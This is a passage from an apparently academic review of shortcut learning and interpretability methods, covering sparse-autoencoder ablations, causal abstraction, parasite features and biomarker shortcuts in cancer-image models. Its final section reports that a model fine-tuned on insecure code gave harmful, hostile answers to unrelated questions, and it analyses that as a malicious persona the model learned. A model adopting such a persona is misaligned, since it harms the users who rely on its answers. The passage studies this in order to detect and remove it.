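One plausible cause is that the biased probe keeps its old threshold after the ablation. Suppose the core feature adds 1 to the probe's score when it is present and the spurious feature adds 4. In the biased data the two always occur together, so the scores are 5 and 0 and the probe's threshold is set at 2.5. On balanced data, the spurious feature determines the probe's predictions, and half of them are right. If a perfect dictionary now removes the spurious feature, the highest possible score is 1, which is below the threshold. Accuracy stays at 50% and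 the benchmark score is zero, although the remaining feature determines the label exactly. Moving the threshold to 0.5 would give 100% accuracy. Real data are noisier, but the example shows why the optional fourth step of SHIFT could matter so much.

These problems make it hard to interpret small improvements. In *Aligned Training*, for instance, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) constrain each feature's two sets of weights to agree. On Pythia-160M, their autoencoders scored better than standard ones throughout. On Gemma-2-2B, they scored slightly worse when fewer than about 110 features were active at once and better above that. The constraint also improved the accuracy of the copy, a more reliable measure, but the results on Gemma-2-2B provide little evidence about whether the method isolates gender better.

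Poor scores could also reflect a real weakness in the dictionaries. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and others in which probes built on a few dictionary features did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the raw representation. They did worse with scarce data, with wrong labels and under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule linking them to the labels does not. A test set that breaks a spurious correlation is a shift of this kind, so the probes should have had an advantage under covariate shift if dictionaries separated core features from spurious ones cleanly. Chanin also cites a 2026 finding that dictionaries of random features matched trained ones on several standard tests.

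### Features that match a concept but never fire

A dictionary can contain a direction that matches a concept almost perfectly and still be useless for ablating it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows this with a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight numbers. The network drops ten of them and represents the other 22 well. Bal trained two autoencoders on these representations, one that keeps four dictionary features active at a time and a worse one that keeps 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the dictionary feature with the most similar direction and ablated it on inputs containing only the known feature.

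In the worse autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matches never fired, so ablating them changed nothing. The paper's abstract misleadingly describes this as up to 77% of the features that pass the usual similarity threshold of 0.90, when only one of the 17 passed it. The more informative figures come from a later run with stricter control of randomness, where 3 of the 18 matches above the threshold never fired in the worse autoencoder, and 2 of 22 in the better one.

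The two failures in the better autoencoder had similarities above 0.999. They occurred because the toy network had stored pairs of features along one axis, in opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned one direction for each pair. Since activations cannot be negative, the dictionary feature fired for one member of the pair but not the other. Bal could still switch on the other member by forcing the dictionary feature to a negative value, so the autoencoder had learned the right direction and failed only to detect that member.

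Gender could well be stored this way. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) point out in *AbsTopK* that standard autoencoders either split such a concept into separate "male" and "female" features or lose one side of it. Their variant allows negative activations, and in their example one feature is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". If a standard dictionary had only the female side, ablating that feature would not affect biographies of men, because the male side would be in the reconstruction error, which SHIFT and the benchmark both leave in place.

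If ablating a gender feature does not change a network's answers, the network's representation of gender may be a harmless leftover that it does not rely on, or the dictionary may have missed part of that representation. Before concluding that it is a leftover, researchers should at least check that the feature fires whenever the concept is present.

It is unclear how common the problem is in real models. Bal tested one published autoencoder for GPT-2-small on 83 concepts. Only seven had a match above a lowered threshold of 0.5, and one of those matches never fired. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate. The low number of matches is discouraging, although Bal had to estimate each concept's direction from only eight positive and eight negative prompts.

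### What a probe reads and what the output uses

A dictionary can also help test which parts of a probe's direction the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using an autoencoder with 16,384 features at the 20th layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". The probe was a direction that separates true statements from false ones in the model's representations. The same method could be applied to a spurious feature, although truth is not one.

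They ranked the dictionary features twice, first by the alignment between a feature's direction and the probe's weights, and then by the slope of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the feature's activation. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, a small overlap but well above the 0.6 or so expected by chance. The share stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

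They then ablated three groups of features: those on both lists, those high on the probe's list only, and random ones. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating probe-only features flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations hadn't simply broken it.

A comparison of groups of exactly 16 features, averaged over five samples of the data, is more informative:

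| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| On both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest slope for the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as ablating the shared features, but flipped half as many answers. Even within a single direction, a probe can get part of its accuracy from features that are present in the network but barely used for its answer.

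The first row of the table limits this conclusion. A feature that aligns with the probe's weights but rarely fires contributes almost nothing to the probe. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activations into account, 16 features flipped nearly as many answers as removing the entire probe direction, which flipped 18.1%. The 12% overlap is between two rankings that ignore how strongly features fire, so it exaggerates the gap between what the probe uses and what the model uses.

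The difference between shared and probe-only features was also smaller in some checks. Choosing the features on one half of the data and ablating them on the other gave rates of 12.2% and 8.5%.

The effect also varied with the number of ablated features. It peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer in the opposite direction. The same cancellation occurs in the last row of the toy network's table, where one weight offsets another. A small total effect therefore does not mean that every feature in the group is unimportant.

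Ablation also did not make the model truthful. In one test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and four changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The shared features push the answer towards "True", whether or not the statement is true. Removing a shortcut could similarly skew answers towards one label, so researchers should report accuracy for each group as well as the share of answers that change.

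All of this comes from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

### Neurons and inputs as simpler alternatives

Sparse autoencoders are worth training only if the network's own neurons are hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they chose neurons using gender labels, worst-group accuracy rose only to 41.5%.

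That result may depend on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues call any single number in a representation a neuron, even if no activation function has processed it, and there is less reason to expect unprocessed numbers to have a meaning of their own. Treating positive and negative values separately may also help, since one neuron could stand for "male" when positive and "female" when negative, like the features Zhu and colleagues describe. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues found dictionary features considerably easier to interpret than neurons in their automated tests.

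A neuron with a clear meaning could still be a poor target for ablation, because it may also carry part of the core feature. Darbinyan and colleagues found such mixing in pretrained image classifiers. A fairer test of whether neurons can replace a dictionary would be to repeat SHIFT with neurons in a larger model, keeping the two signs apart.

UNMASK, a method from August 2026, verifies shortcuts from inputs alone, without access to the network's internals. In the biography task, too, the balanced test set revealed the shortcut without a dictionary. Answers matched gender 87.4% of the time, and the worst group's accuracy was 24.4%. If the question is only whether a network relies on a known cue, a sparse autoencoder therefore has to improve on a direct test that takes little compute. It might still help by revealing a cue nobody had thought to vary, or by providing a feature to remove when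 the training data contain no counterexamples.

### Dictionaries fitted at successive checkpoints

The experiments so far examine a finished model. To study persistence, one would save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, fit a dictionary at each, and follow the spurious feature from one to the next. At each checkpoint, researchers could measure how strongly the feature fires, which shows presence, and what happens to the output and the training loss when they ablate it, which shows reliance. The five candidate reasons for persistence predict different results:

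| Reason the shortcut persists | What the series of dictionaries should show |
|---|---|
| The loss still rewards it | The feature keeps firing, and ablating it raises the training loss |
| Gradients fade | Weakening the feature would lower the training loss, but it hardly changes between checkpoints |
| Separate neurons hold it | The same neurons keep producing the feature while others take up the core feature |
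| The network memorises exceptions | New features appear that fire on individual minority examples, and ablating them changes the answers on those examples only |
| It is a harmless leftover | The feature keeps firing, but ablating it changes neither the output nor the loss |

The first and last rows would be hard to tell apart late in training. In the two-score model, a shortcut that no longer changes any answers still lowers the loss, but only slightly. Researchers would have to measure the loss precisely, because counting changed answers would miss the effect.

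Fitting a new dictionary at each checkpoint makes features harder to track. Chanin cites a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. A gender feature could therefore vanish between two checkpoints because the dictionary changed, not the network. Fitting two dictionaries at the same checkpoint would show how much variation to expect, and starting each dictionary from the previous one should reduce it. Fitting on data with a high p favors merging the core and spurious features, so a balanced set would be safer. Neurons would avoid some of this trouble because each keeps its place in the network throughout training.

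Some published work comes close. The training curves of Karvonen and colleagues and of Chanin follow checkpoints of the autoencoder while the language model stays fixed, so they don't show how the model's features develop. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues also compared autoencoders fitted to a Pythia model with about a billion weights before and after training. The autoencoders for the trained model were clearly better at removing spurious correlations, and an ordinary probe on the model's representation was 94% accurate, against 84% for the untrained model. Much of what a probe can detect was therefore present before training, as in the tests on random copies of BERT. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study how representations change when models train on their own output, and its measures include the same spurious-correlation score.

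None of these studies tracks a known spurious feature through training. The Boolean tasks of Qiu and colleagues would be a good place to start, because the input weights already show which neurons hold the spurious feature. Researchers could check whether a dictionary finds that feature at every checkpoint before relying on one in a network where the weights can't confirm the result.

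## Testing causal models of what a network computes

Ablating a dictionary feature can show that a bird classifier depends on an image's background, but not how the classifier combines the background with the bird. The background might shift every score a little, or it might matter only when the bird is hard to see. Researchers can distinguish these cases by writing each as a small causal model and checking which one correctly predicts how the network responds to interventions.

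### Three causal models of one classifier

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. A structural causal model has a set of variables, each with a mechanism, a function that sets the variable's value from the values of others. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms in place.

For a bird classifier, let f(x) be the score for image x, with positive scores meaning "waterbird". Let C(x) be the core part, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, and S(x) the spurious part, positive for water and negative for land. Three rival models have these variables but different mechanisms for the score:

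- Core only: f = C. The network may represent the background, but S is inert.
- Core plus spurious: f = C + S.
- Spurious as a backup: f = C when the size of C is at least 1.5, and f = C + S otherwise. (The threshold of 1.5 is arbitrary.)

An interchange intervention on such a model keeps the base image x but gives one variable the value it takes on a source image x′. In the core-plus-spurious model, swapping the spurious part gives

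f = C(x) + S(x′).

Suppose an image of a waterbird on water has C = 2 and S = 1.28, the value of S that minimises the loss for that C at p = 0.9. Replacing S with the value from an image with a land background, −1.28, lowers the score from 3.28 to 0.72 and the probability of "waterbird" from 0.96 to 0.67. The predicted label stays the same, so the swap doesn't change accuracy on this image even though the network relies on the background. If the bird is half hidden and C is only 1, the same swap lowers the score from 2.28 to −0.28, and the predicted label becomes wrong.

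| Model | Score before and after the swap, clear bird (C = 2) | Score before and after the swap, half-hidden bird (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Core only | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Core plus spurious | 3.28 → 0.72 | 2.28 → −0.28 |
| Spurious as a backup | 2 → 2 | 2.28 → −0.28 |

None of the three causal models predicts a changed label when the bird is clearly visible. A changed label on a half-hidden bird rules out the core-only model but fits the other two. Researchers can tell those two apart only by how the score changes on clearly visible birds. The test therefore needs scores as well as labels, on images whose core signals vary in strength.

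Scores also show the effect of a swap better than probabilities, which barely change once the network is confident. When C is 5, the swap still lowers the score by 2.2 but lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.980.

### When a causal model describes a network

A network is itself a causal model whose variables are its activations. To compare it with a simpler model, researchers need a translation between the two. Geiger and colleagues divide the neurons into groups that don't overlap, one for each variable in the simple model and one for neurons that the simple model ignores. For each variable, a function turns the group's activations into the variable's value. Together these functions form a map τ from states of the network to states of the simple model. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if

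τ(network after intervention i) = simple model after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the simple model. Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening.

The paper illustrates this with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It takes four shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The simple model computes whether the first pair matches, whether the second does, and whether those two results agree. Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". If the source's first pair doesn't match, swapping in that result makes the answer "true", because both intermediate results are now "false". With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 swaps for each intermediate variable and 531,441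 for both together. The network and the simple model agree on all of them.

Trained networks rarely match a simple model exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same answer.

A wrong causal model can score well. Suppose a network computes C + S, with the values above, and 10% of its test images show half-hidden birds. The core-only model fails only when the bird is half hidden and the swapped-in background points to the wrong class. If the source backgrounds are balanced, this happens for half of the half-hidden birds, or 5% of test images, so the model's IIA is 95%.

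Geiger and colleagues also define a more general measure that lets researchers choose how to compare the outputs and which interventions to include. If researchers compare changes in the score, the core-only model is wrong by 2.56 on every swap that changes the background.

### Learning where a variable sits

A network does not have to store a variable in separate neurons. In the last row of the toy network's table, the representation is (c + s, s), the last-layer weights are (3, −3), and the score is 3c. A waterbird on water gives (2, 1), and the same bird on land gives (0, −1). Replacing only the second number of the first representation with the second number of the other gives (2, −1), which no image produces. The score becomes 9, although changing the background of the image would leave it at 3.

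Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees solves the problem. Let u be the sum of the two numbers divided by √2, and let v be the first minus the second, divided by √2. The score depends only on v, while the sign of u always matches the background. Swapping u between the two images turns (2, 1) into (0, −1), which is the representation of the bird on land, and the score stays at 3. The core-only model therefore fits, and the network represents the background without using it to compute the score.

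Distributed alignment search, the method that *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns such a rotation by gradient descent. Let h and h′ be the representations of the base and source images at one layer, and R an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. If the variable occupies one coordinate and r is the first row of R, the swap is

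h_new = h + (r·(h′ − h)) r.

The network then finishes its computation from h_new. Training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts R to minimise

−log P(answer that the simple model gives after the swap),

averaged over pairs of inputs. Researchers then compute the IIA on new pairs. A variable can also occupy several coordinates, and in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) the search learns how many it needs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the coordinates left over as a subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

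The original paper found perfect alignments for two relations: whether two objects are equal, and whether one word's meaning implies another's. The implication subspace broke down into parts that represented the identities of the individual words, but the equality subspace did not. A subspace that acts like "waterbird" could similarly combine a part for the bird's shape with a part for the water, so researchers would have to check for such parts before treating it as the core feature.

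The choice of pairs matters as much as the search. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model in whose training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that fires for "doctor" then fires equally for "male", and only inputs outside the training data can show which of the two it represents.

The same ambiguity can hide a shortcut when p is high. For example, researchers might use Waterbirds training images to search for the core-only model's variable in a network that classifies birds entirely by background. If the search finds the background direction, the network's answer after a swap follows the source's background, while the core-only model's answer follows the source's bird. The two answers agree for 95% of sources, so the core-only model gets an IIA of 95% even though the network ignores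 the bird. On balanced images, the IIA would be 50%.

### Features that a network never uses

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, even with balanced data, the search can join two unrelated directions into a feature that the network does not use. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the other steers the output.

Suppose an English language model has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. We add one neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model's output stays the same on every input. Then we take the direction halfway between this neuron and the verb-number direction, and swap the activation along it between a sentence about a man and one about a woman. The difference in gender also moves the representation along the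 verb-number direction, which can change "is" to "are". The swap makes it look as if gender controls verb number, although nothing in the network connects them.

A background can behave like the inert neuron. Suppose the toy network's representation is (c, 3s), where c is the bird type and s is the background, and its last-layer weights are (3, 0). The score is then 3c, so the background has no effect on it. A waterbird has the representation (1, 3) on water and (1, −3) on land. Replacing the first representation's component along (1, 1)/√2 with the second's subtracts 3 from both numbers, which gives (−2, 0). The score falls from 3 to −6, so the network appears to classify the bird by its background.

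This particular mistake is easy to catch, because the network classifies waterbirds on land correctly without any intervention. But a background that a network represents and does not use still provides one of the two directions the construction needs. If the last layer is a linear classifier, the other direction is always available in the final representation, because moving along that layer's weight vector changes the score.

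A rotation reads and writes along the same direction. More general invertible linear maps can read along one direction r and write along another, w:

h_new = h + (r·(h′ − h)) w.

These maps can also amplify the difference they read. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the groups are far enough apart relative to the variation within them. For example, suppose two backgrounds lie beyond +3 and −3 along the separating direction, and images with the same background differ by at most 0.2 along it. Suppose also that every image lies at +1 or −1 along a perpendicular steering direction, where any position beyond ±0.5 determines the network's answer. With any amplification between 0.25 and 2.5, a swap between different backgrounds always pushes the answer to the intended side, and a swap between images with the same background never changes it. A second theorem covers rotations,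 which need stricter conditions because they cannot amplify.

### Agreement, sentiment and addition

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more general than rotations to look for these features in trained language models. Each map rotates the representation, applies an invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and swaps one of the two.

For the agreement task, they trained maps to make the models use plural verbs when the subject was a woman and singular verbs when it was a man, a rule that no English speaker follows. The richer maps steered the verbs of Pythia-1B more consistently than rotations did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the swap with a richer map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 at the best layer, compared with 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so restricting the search to rotations may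 not prevent the problem.

Another task looks more like a shortcut. The model read a sentence describing a food or an entertainment item in positive or negative terms, such as "was impressive and rewarding", and had to name the sentiment. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the topic control the answer, though the topic gives no information about the sentiment. On new sentences, swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the intended answer over the other by about 37.

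In the addition task, the hypothesis was reasonable. When the ones digits of a sum add up to more than 9, a carry raises the tens digit by one. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that the model contains a carry variable. Swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to produce this effect, but the richer maps succeeded. Three checks suggested that they had not found a real carry variable:

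- Removing the two-dimensional subspace left the model's accuracy at 98.8%, close to its normal 99.1% and to the 99.1% it averaged without a random subspace of the same size. The test isn't conclusive, because other parts of a network can compensate for a missing one.
- The same method could make the carry signal change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6% each time. Ordinary addition has no use for a carry that adds 7.
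- When the researchers moved inputs to every point in the subspace and recorded the answers, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the answers changed along the other. In a control task, where a singular or plural subject really does determine the verb, each input already lay in the region that produced its own answer.

The network may still encode a carry variable nonlinearly. The experiment shows that high accuracy after swaps is not enough to establish that such a variable exists, even when the simple model correctly predicts the network's ordinary answers.

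### Maps that fit any algorithm

Testing whether a network implements an algorithm is uninformative if the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables can be any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with such maps, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network under five assumptions: the possible inputs form a countable set, no layer loses information about the input, each layer can produce every output, the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, and the network solves the task. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that training on limited data will find one that works on new inputs.

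In the experiments, however, training often found such a map. A small network with random weights reached an IIA above 80% on the equality task with the most complex map. On a task of identifying which of two people receives something, language models with random weights reached 100%, even though they could not do the task. The choice of map also changed the conclusions about trained networks. Linear maps suggested that the equality variables became hard to find in the third layer, but nonlinear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer.

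Restricting the maps makes the test somewhat informative again, but researchers then have to assume how networks encode information. If they allow only linear maps and find no effect of the background, the network may still encode the background nonlinearly. If they allow nonlinear maps and find an effect, the map may have created it.

### The dispute over unused directions

Makelov and others raised a related problem in 2024, which *Parasite Features* summarises. They considered one direction that separates the inputs but has no effect on later layers, and a second, dormant direction that affects the output but doesn't vary across normal inputs. Swapping activations along a direction between the two activates the dormant one and changes the output. Makelov and others called this an illusion because the intervention gets its information from a direction that doesn't affect later layers.

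Wu and others replied the same year that a real feature can also extend into directions that later layers ignore. Suppose a network stores the bird as (c, c), and the last layer reads only the first number. The network stores the bird along the direction (1, 1), so a swap along that direction changes both numbers, but only the change to the first affects the output. Showing that an intervention uses ignored directions is therefore not enough to dismiss it.

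Sutter and colleagues treat the illusions that Makelov and others described as a special case of their result. The separating direction in a parasite feature may affect other outputs, and the steering direction may be active on normal inputs. The feature is false because the network does not connect the two directions.

According to Sutter and colleagues, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes between harmless departures from normal activations and those that trigger behaviour the network would not otherwise show. But a swap through a parasite feature may end at a representation that the network often produces for different inputs, which makes some parasite features hard to detect by looking for unusual activations.

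### Several models can fit at once

Even if a simple model passes every test, other models may pass too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A model with only A, one with only B and one with both all reproduce the normal outputs. Preferring the smallest model does not settle the choice, because the models with only A and only B are the same size.

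If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1 but the model with only B predicts 0, which rules out that model. Setting B to 1 on the same input rules out the model with only A.

A network trained at p = 1 could have this structure, with A responding to the bird and B to the background. As long as the two agree, nobody can tell from the outputs whether the network uses the bird, the background or both. Swaps that put a landbird with water, or a waterbird with land, can distinguish these possibilities.

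Adding interventions of this kind never increases the number of models that fit perfectly, but more than one may still fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the models that fit. A test of the bird classifier that uses only clear birds and records only labels gives all three models an IIA of 100%, so we should conclude that any of them could be right.

### Checks that reduce false positives

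*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that researchers should test explanations statistically against alternatives. Researchers usually report IIA as a single number, although it depends on a limited sample of pairs and often on a partly random search. With 50 test pairs, an IIA of 95% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, not counting variation between searches.

The comparison with randomly weighted copies, which undercut many of the probes on BERT, works for these searches too, and a cheaper version randomises only one block. It shows whether training matters, but a parasite feature could pass it, because training probably sharpens the directions that the feature joins. The checks therefore work best together:

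| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same search on networks with random weights | Maps flexible enough to fit any network | Parasite features that depend on trained directions |
| Run the same search for a rule known to be false | Flexible maps and parasite features | A parasite feature in the real task when the false rule happens to be harder to fit |
| Remove the subspace | Features that the network does not need | Used features for which other parts compensate |
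| Map the answers across the subspace | Separate reading and steering directions | Structure that involves more dimensions than the plot shows |
| Change the cue in the input and compare the result with the internal swap | Internal effects with no counterpart in normal behaviour | Cues that researchers cannot edit on their own |

The last check suits spurious features especially well because researchers can edit them directly in the input, for example by pasting a bird onto a different background, whereas editing the carry in a sum means changing its digits. In the toy network with the inert background, changing the background leaves the score at 3, while the swap along the 45-degree direction gives −6. This mismatch shows that the direction doesn't capture the background's real effect on the score. In a network that really computes C + S, both methods should lower the score by 2.56.

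Another safeguard would be to search for subspaces without specifying what they should encode. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) learned a rotation that divides a representation into subspaces that are as independent as possible. In five tests on known mechanisms in GPT-2 Small, they measured how strongly the effect of swapping one piece of information was concentrated in a few subspaces. The average score was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best baseline and 0.21 for a random rotation. If a subspace from such a search matched the one found for a shortcut, that result would be more credible.

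However, the method merges subspaces that share a lot of information. With equally common classes and p = 0.95, bird and background share about 0.71 of a possible 1 bit, so the method might put both in the same subspace if fitted on biased data. Fitting it on balanced data would reduce that risk.

### Following a causal model through training

Sutter, Minder and colleagues followed the alignment between a network and a simple model through training, in the equality and names tasks. A language model with 410 million weights began to learn the names task at around step 3,000. The most complex map reached nearly perfect IIA at every step, even before training. With linear maps, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end. A rise in IIA is therefore informative about learning only if the maps are simple enough to fail before training.

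Neither task contains a spurious feature, so the study does not show whether a network moves from one causal model of a shortcut to another as it trains. The same procedure could test this by fitting the three rival models at each checkpoint, using balanced pairs.

The result would depend on whether researchers recorded labels or scores. In the two-score model at p = 0.9, swapping the background stops changing the label once the core part passes 1.42. Researchers who recorded only labels would therefore conclude that the network had switched to the core-only model at that point, even though the background's effect on the scores had barely changed.

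## Cancer-image models and fine-tuned language models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the shortcut or could edit it. Medical data and internet text contain unplanned cues that correlate with the label, and people who test a finished model often cannot retrain it.

### Biomarkers that occur together

*AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a University of Warwick press release from March 2026, describes a study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* by Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and others. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, and compared leading models that predict biomarkers from microscope images of tissue. These biomarkers are molecular properties of a tumour, such as a mutation in a particular gene, that help doctors choose a treatment. Reading them from an image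 would be faster and cheaper than a molecular test.

Biomarkers often occur together. Mutations in the BRAF gene, for example, often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), an accumulation of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A model can therefore predict BRAF mutations by detecting MSI. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| MSI present | 100 | 100 |
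| MSI absent | 40 | 760 |

A model that detects only MSI would predict BRAF status correctly in 860 of these 1,000 tumours. Given one tumour with the mutation and one without, it would rank them correctly about 80% of the time, counting ties as half. Within each group, with or without MSI, it would give every tumour the same prediction, so its ranking would be no better than chance. Its accuracy among tumours without MSI would still be 95%, because mutations are rare in that group, even though it would miss all of them.

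The Warwick researchers ran this kind of test on real models. Accuracy fell substantially when they looked only at MSI-positive tumours or only at high-grade breast cancers. According to *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions*, a report in the trade magazine The Pathologist, performance often depended on related biomarkers, tumour grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks) or the total number of mutations. On certain tasks the models were just over 80% accurate, while tumour grade alone gave about 75%. The difference could come from the biomarker's own effect on the tissue or from another correlated cue.

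In the two-score model, the spurious part of the score is the same for every tumour in a subgroup, so the ranking inside the subgroup depends only on the core part. Performance there measures how good the core part is. The gap between that and overall performance measures what the shortcut adds, but only roughly, because a subgroup can also be harder in itself. High-grade tumours probably resemble one another more than tumours of all grades do, so even a model without a shortcut might lose some accuracy on them.

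Tests of this kind need no access to training or to the model's internals. But researchers cannot remove the MSI from a tumour image while leaving the BRAF mutation, the way they can paste a bird onto another background, so they have to infer the model's reliance on MSI by comparing different patients. This comparison also cannot show whether the representation contains a usable BRAF signal that the output does not use. A linear probe fitted only on MSI-positive tumours would test that.

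It is also possible that a BRAF mutation leaves little trace in the tissue apart from the traces of MSI. The best image model would then use MSI, and more training would not change that. Nagarajan and colleagues excluded this case from their theory. The pathology study is therefore good evidence that shortcuts affect models meant for clinical use, but weak evidence about why shortcuts persist.

The link between BRAF and MSI also differs from the link between birds and backgrounds because it is biological, so it should hold to some degree in new hospitals. A model could then keep its average accuracy at another hospital while its errors fall on patients whose tumours don't fit the pattern. In the invented example, these are the 100 patients with MSI and no mutation, and the 40 with a mutation and no MSI.

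### A persona that comes with the task

Developers usually adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller, selected dataset. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned a coding model on insecure code and found that it gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions about ethics, history or personal advice. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains emergent misalignment as a form of shortcut learning. Betley and others had another model write the training examples and instructed it to hide subtle vulnerabilities as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore combined the task of writing insecure code with the persona of someone concealing bad intentions. In a structural causal model, the way the curators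 made the data is a common cause of both. The persona corresponds to the spurious feature, although it is a manner of writing and not a property of the input, and p is 1 because every example pairs it with the task.

A control experiment by Betley and others supports this account. They kept the insecure code but presented it as educational, and the fine-tuned model did not become misaligned. The task was the same, so the framing must have caused the difference.

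Gilligan-Lee and colleagues write the model's answer y to a prompt x as a mixture over personas k:

P(y | x) = Σₖ P(y | x, k) · P(k | x).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious persona would give a misaligned answer to a history question 80% of the time. If the pretrained model adopts that persona with probability 0.001, it gives a misaligned answer 0.08% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the probability to 0.05, the rate becomes 4%.

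The equation is a law of probability that would hold whatever the model had learned, so it does not explain why the probability should rise on history questions as well as coding questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the shift affects every prompt because every training example had the same persona. Two findings make this more plausible. They cite a 2025 result by Soligo and others that one linear direction governs emergent misalignment, and that ablating it neutralises the behaviour in several different fine-tuned models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares the neurons of fine-tuned models, some of them with emergent misalignment, with those of the original models, and concludes that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If the persona already exists in the pretrained model, fine-tuning only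 has to make the model use it more often.

### Finding the persona in the weight update

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tune with LoRA, a common method that freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns a small addition ΔW to it. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each piece reads the input along one direction v and writes to the output along one direction u. The numbers σ, called singular values, give the sizes of the pieces in descending order. The proposal is that the largest piece belongs to the persona, so researchers can find it without labelling any examples. This depends on three assumptions about the gradients of the training examples:

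- The persona is coherent. It contributes the same matrix, u_S v_Sᵀ, to every example's gradient, multiplied by a positive number that averages ᾱ.
- The task is complex. Its average contribution μ is spread over r pieces of roughly equal size, such as database attacks, memory errors and passwords written into the code.
- The persona is surprising. Its average contribution ᾱ is much larger than the size of μ, because the pretrained model has no reason to expect a malicious author, and safety training has just suppressed such personas.

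Suppose the persona contributes one piece of size 3 and the task contributes nine separate pieces of size 1. The task's total size (the square root of the sum of squares) is also 3. But the persona's piece is still the largest, so the top singular vectors recover it exactly.

The theorem bounds how well this works in general:

|u₁·u_S| · |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − (a term that shrinks as 1/√N),

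where N is the number of training examples and 1 means a perfect match. For the example above, ignoring the last term, the bound is 1/3, so it can be far below the true match. With a task of only four pieces and the same total size, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing. If the persona is five times as large as the task and r is 9, it is 0.87.

The theorem's result depends mostly on the third assumption. If the persona's contribution is far larger than the whole task's, the largest piece must lie close to the persona even when the task is simple. The theorem then shows little more than that the biggest influence on the weights is the easiest to find. It also treats ΔW as a sum of gradients that all have this form, but real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change as the model learns.

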